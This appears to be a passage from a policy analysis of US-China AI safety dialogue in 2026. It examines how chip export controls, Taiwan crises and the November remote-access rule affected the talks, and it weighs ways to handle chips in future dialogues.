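The AI company Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy memo that export controls leave more time for safety. It expected that if Chinese models caught up with American ones, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time making them safe, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. For example, a developer that needs 60 days to test a model properly could finish the tests and still release first if it had a 90-day lead over its nearest rival. With a 30-day lead, it would have to either cut the tests short or risk releasing second.

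Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from tighter controls. Its argument applies better to the leader than to the company behind, which may skip tests to catch up. The leader must also be willing to use the extra time for safety. In September, Trump cited America's lead as a reason not to add guardrails.

It is also unclear how well the controls preserve the American lead. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by China Daily, the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI. But the gap might have closed sooner without them. The controls were also incomplete, because Washington approved limited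 sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January and Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad.

Controls may also speed up the race by making Beijing think it needs its own chips quickly. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to develop their own chip technology, although he thought they were probably many years behind (AsiaOne).

Adding chips to the agenda might not address what makes developers rush. Without arguing about export licences, AI scientists could study the narrower question of whether developers spend less time on testing when their rivals are close. Companies announce release dates and often describe their tests, so researchers from both countries could compare this public information.

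### Disputes that stop talks from outside

A crisis over Taiwan can disrupt a dialogue even when Taiwan isn't on the agenda. Three days after Nancy Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022, China's Foreign Ministry cancelled three sets of military talks. It also suspended climate talks and four kinds of cooperation on law enforcement and migration, including work against drug trafficking and transnational crime.

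None of the suspended talks on climate or crime was about Taiwan. Both countries want to catch drug traffickers, just as both want to stop terrorists from misusing AI, but this shared interest did not protect the talks on crime. Beijing was punishing Washington, so it had reason to choose talks that Washington valued. Putting Taiwan on the climate agenda would not have prevented the suspension.

The suspensions varied widely in length. The two countries resumed climate talks after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, about three months after the suspension. Regular defence policy talks and a working group on drugs had to wait until January 2024, about 17 months after it.

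In November 2023 the United States and China held their first consultations in years on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation. On 17 July 2024 a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said Beijing had put off discussing another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. Yet four months later Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The suspension therefore didn't prevent progress on a closely related subject, though that progress came from the presidents.

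Crises that don't involve Taiwan can also disrupt talks. Kimmel writes that China pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Choosing better topics would not have protected meetings planned for those months.

Governments may be less likely to suspend unofficial talks, because doing so hurts the other government less. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams were still working on their shared glossary in February 2023, six months after Pelosi's visit and in the same month as the balloon incident. This is only one dialogue, and its leaders are unusually well connected. Organisers of other dialogues could agree beforehand what to do in a crisis, such as moving the meeting online or postponing it to a fixed date while one person on each side stays in contact.

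### The argument of 2026 over chips and dialogue

How export controls should fit with safety talks became a pressing question in May 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering a dialogue. Domino Theory found that some American experts wanted to keep or tighten the controls, while others wanted to loosen them.

McGuire wants tighter controls alongside a narrowly targeted dialogue. He argues that a bigger lead would let the United States develop the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. Anthropic's memo also argues for tighter controls. Bessent agreed in May that the lead was necessary, saying he didn't think the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. He did not say then how much the lead depended on export controls, but six months later his department helped write stricter ones.

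Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, warns against tightening export controls. He points out that Anthropic's memo doesn't explain how a deeper safety dialogue would survive the diplomatic effects of stricter controls. He also thinks publicly describing China's progress as the product of loopholes and theft will make technical talks harder.

Mallaby wants Washington to consider loosening export controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and says the United States shouldn't treat them as non-negotiable.

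None of these people argues for leaving the controls exactly as they are. Xiao comes closest. She advises the governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, a temporary standstill that would leave existing controls in place. Kimmel, like MacCarthy and Schonander, mainly wants to keep the subject out of the safety talks, whatever happens to the controls.

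McGuire and Mallaby disagree about what would persuade Beijing. McGuire's plan depends on China accepting rules from a country that is restricting it, which Triolo gives good reason to doubt. Mallaby's plan is an exchange like the one in the earlier payoff example, where loosening part of the chip controls could make a package acceptable to both sides. Its weakness is that Beijing could break a safety promise at any time, but Washington can't take chips back after a company has delivered them. Rented computing power would suit such an exchange better than chip sales, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. American licences now partly govern that access.

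### The November rule as a test

The rule on remote access tests whether governments can discuss AI safety while they fight over chips. This table shows how closely the safety discussions and the chip dispute overlapped.

| Date in 2026 | AI talks | Technology restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Governments are preparing the dialogue | China announces countermeasures against US restrictions |
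| 20 September | Bessent and He Lifeng hold the first exchange | |
| 10 November | Bessent promises to share best practices on testing models | |
| 16 November | | US announces the remote-access rule |
| 17 November | | Two Chinese ministries threaten a response |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | The rule takes effect |
| 20 November | Bessent announces an understanding on military AI | Bessent says the US has curtailed remote access |

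Before the rule, Chinese companies could use advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia without importing them. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion to China. But Stan reports, citing Bloomberg, that Chinese companies can still rent capacity in data centres inside the United States.

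Export controls were difficult to separate from the AI dialogue because the same institutions handled both. The Treasury helped write the rule, and its secretary leads the dialogue. China's commerce ministry runs the trade consultations through which the AI talks take place. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the ministry threatening countermeasures if Washington persisted. The ministry also said it hoped to settle differences through consultation. The American press release called the restricted chips "super intelligence" chips, the same term the administration uses for the subject of the dialogue.

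The presidents nevertheless did not let the dispute disrupt their meeting. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. Bessent said afterwards that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". The first exchange also took place despite further disputes that summer. The August countermeasures included tighter Chinese export controls on drones and a security review of imported printers (China Daily, 2026, *China hits back at US with countermeasures*). In early September, a report about a blacklisted Chinese server maker's American subsidiary added to the uncertainty over the coming AI talks (Pao, 2026, *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*).

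The follow-up exchange promised for November apparently did not take place, which is evidence on the other side. The chip rule may have been the cause, but neither government seems to have publicly blamed it, and the delegations may not have been ready. It is also hard to know how much the Shenzhen meeting proves, because both presidents had strong reasons to meet, including a fragile trade truce, and China was hosting the wider summit. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes punitive action on technology before such meetings, so Beijing may have expected something like the chip rule.

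Diplomacy may also have affected the controls. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions involving Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, American critics have some reason to fear that good relations give Beijing more time, although Trump was talking about the overall relationship, not the AI dialogue. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* shows that officials were preparing the remote-access rule by late August, before the September summit. They released it in November, after press reports that the Commerce Department had failed to stop chip smuggling and amid a scandal at Nvidia.

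That timing makes Xiao's standstill hard to achieve. A government under pressure at home may not wait for a dialogue to finish, and organisers of unofficial talks will rarely know its plans in advance.

Some effects of the rule have yet to appear. Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington refrains from new technology restrictions and China keeps supplying critical minerals. China's suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November, so Beijing could retaliate by letting the suspension lapse. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The trade truce ends before that, on 10 January. The months around those dates will put more strain on the AI dialogue than one cordial meeting did.

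### Middle courses

Organisers can include chips in a dialogue without making them a main topic. Some of the four main ways to do this have been tried much more than others.

Chips can be discussed in **a separate session**, ideally with some different participants. The official AI exchange of September 2026 was close to the reverse, an AI discussion inside a trade negotiation (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). It produced plans for an incident channel, which the two sides proposed despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). The National Committee's unofficial digital-economy dialogue covered semiconductors, but its participants knew the chip trade. No published account of a scientists' safety dialogue appears to describe a separate session on chips, and many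 participants in these dialogues would have little to say in one.

**A fixed time for grievances** lets each side state its complaint before moving on. This seems to be untested in AI talks, or at least nobody has published an account of it. If 20 people each spend five minutes responding to a complaint about chips, they use 100 minutes. If the two delegations each make one ten-minute statement and nobody replies, they use 20. The time limit works only if the chair is willing to interrupt a senior guest. Participants could also tell their colleagues at home that they had raised the matter. Two hostile speeches could make the rest of the day less productive, so written statements sent round before the meeting might be better.

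**Treating chips only as a technical matter of verification** suits AI scientists best, and the IDAIS participants did this in Venice when they suggested verification devices on chips. Participants in a new talk could discuss an invented country with invented data centres, and agree not to discuss real licences or smuggling routes. They would still face the amnesty problem as soon as somebody asked which chips to count. The chair could record that question and pass it to people who work on trade. This approach gives a Chinese participant little opportunity to object to the controls themselves.

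**A parallel dialogue** lets a different group discuss the dispute. For chips, the official trade consultations and the digital-economy dialogue already exist. For Taiwan, the New York-based National Committee on American Foreign Policy has long held unofficial meetings with participants from the United States, China and Taiwan. These groups have the right expertise, but they may not know what the AI scientists need from them. One or two people who attend both the AI talks and the parallel dialogue could explain, for example, whether a proposed chip-tracking rule would make a safety agreement easier or harder to verify.

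For chips, organisers could combine a technical session on verification with a link to an existing trade dialogue, and neither would require AI scientists to defend their governments' policies. The Taiwan dispute has no comparable technical part that the scientists could usefully discuss. A parallel dialogue is the only one of the four options that suits it, together with a plan for what the AI group will do if a crisis over the island begins.
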